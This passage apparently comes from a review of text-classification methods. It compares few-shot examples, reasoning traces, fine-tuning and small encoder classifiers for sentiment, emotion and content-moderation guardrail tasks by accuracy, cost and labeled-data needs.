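Examples helped more than thinking on all three datasets. The difference was largest on Amazon reviews, perhaps because examples show where "positive" ends and "strongly positive" begins, a convention that a model can't work out by reasoning. On GoEmotions, thinking and examples together did best, with an average of 41.7. The comparison slightly favours examples because it uses the best number of examples for each model, up to 50, which is known only from the test results.

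Examples also add to the cost. Fifty examples of 60 tokens each add 3,000 input tokens to every request. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, those examples cost as much as a 600-token trace, unless the service discounts repeated text. But the model can process the examples in parallel, so the response is still much faster than one that includes a trace.

With more labeled examples, a developer can train the model itself. In Shi and colleagues' study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 62.9 with direct answers and 64.1 with chain-of-thought prompting. After training on labeled examples for each task, it averaged 88.5 with direct answers.

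Much smaller classifiers can be enough. Na trained a 395-million-parameter encoder, a network that reads the whole text at once and scores each label without writing anything. It learned only from GuardReasoner's labels. Its average F1 was 82.9, compared with 82.1 and 82.5 for the GuardReasoner models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and it needed about a hundredth of the computing. The encoder's original training was more recent, so its small lead doesn't show that reasoning did harm.

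*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that check chatbot replies, some of which include images. A 2-billion-parameter classifier without reasoning averaged 77.3, and a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 76.6. The classifier scored higher on the two largest text datasets, while reasoning models scored slightly higher on several smaller ones.

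The drawback of these classifiers is that they need many labeled examples. GuardReasoner's training set has more than 127,000, while a company with a new moderation rule may have only a few hundred. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that when data was scarce, reinforcement learning did substantially better than ordinary training on labels and could need only a tenth to a hundredth as many examples. But the models' reasoning sometimes shrank to almost nothing during reinforcement learning, and their confidence scores tended to cluster at two extremes, which makes it hard to set a threshold that keeps false alarms rare.
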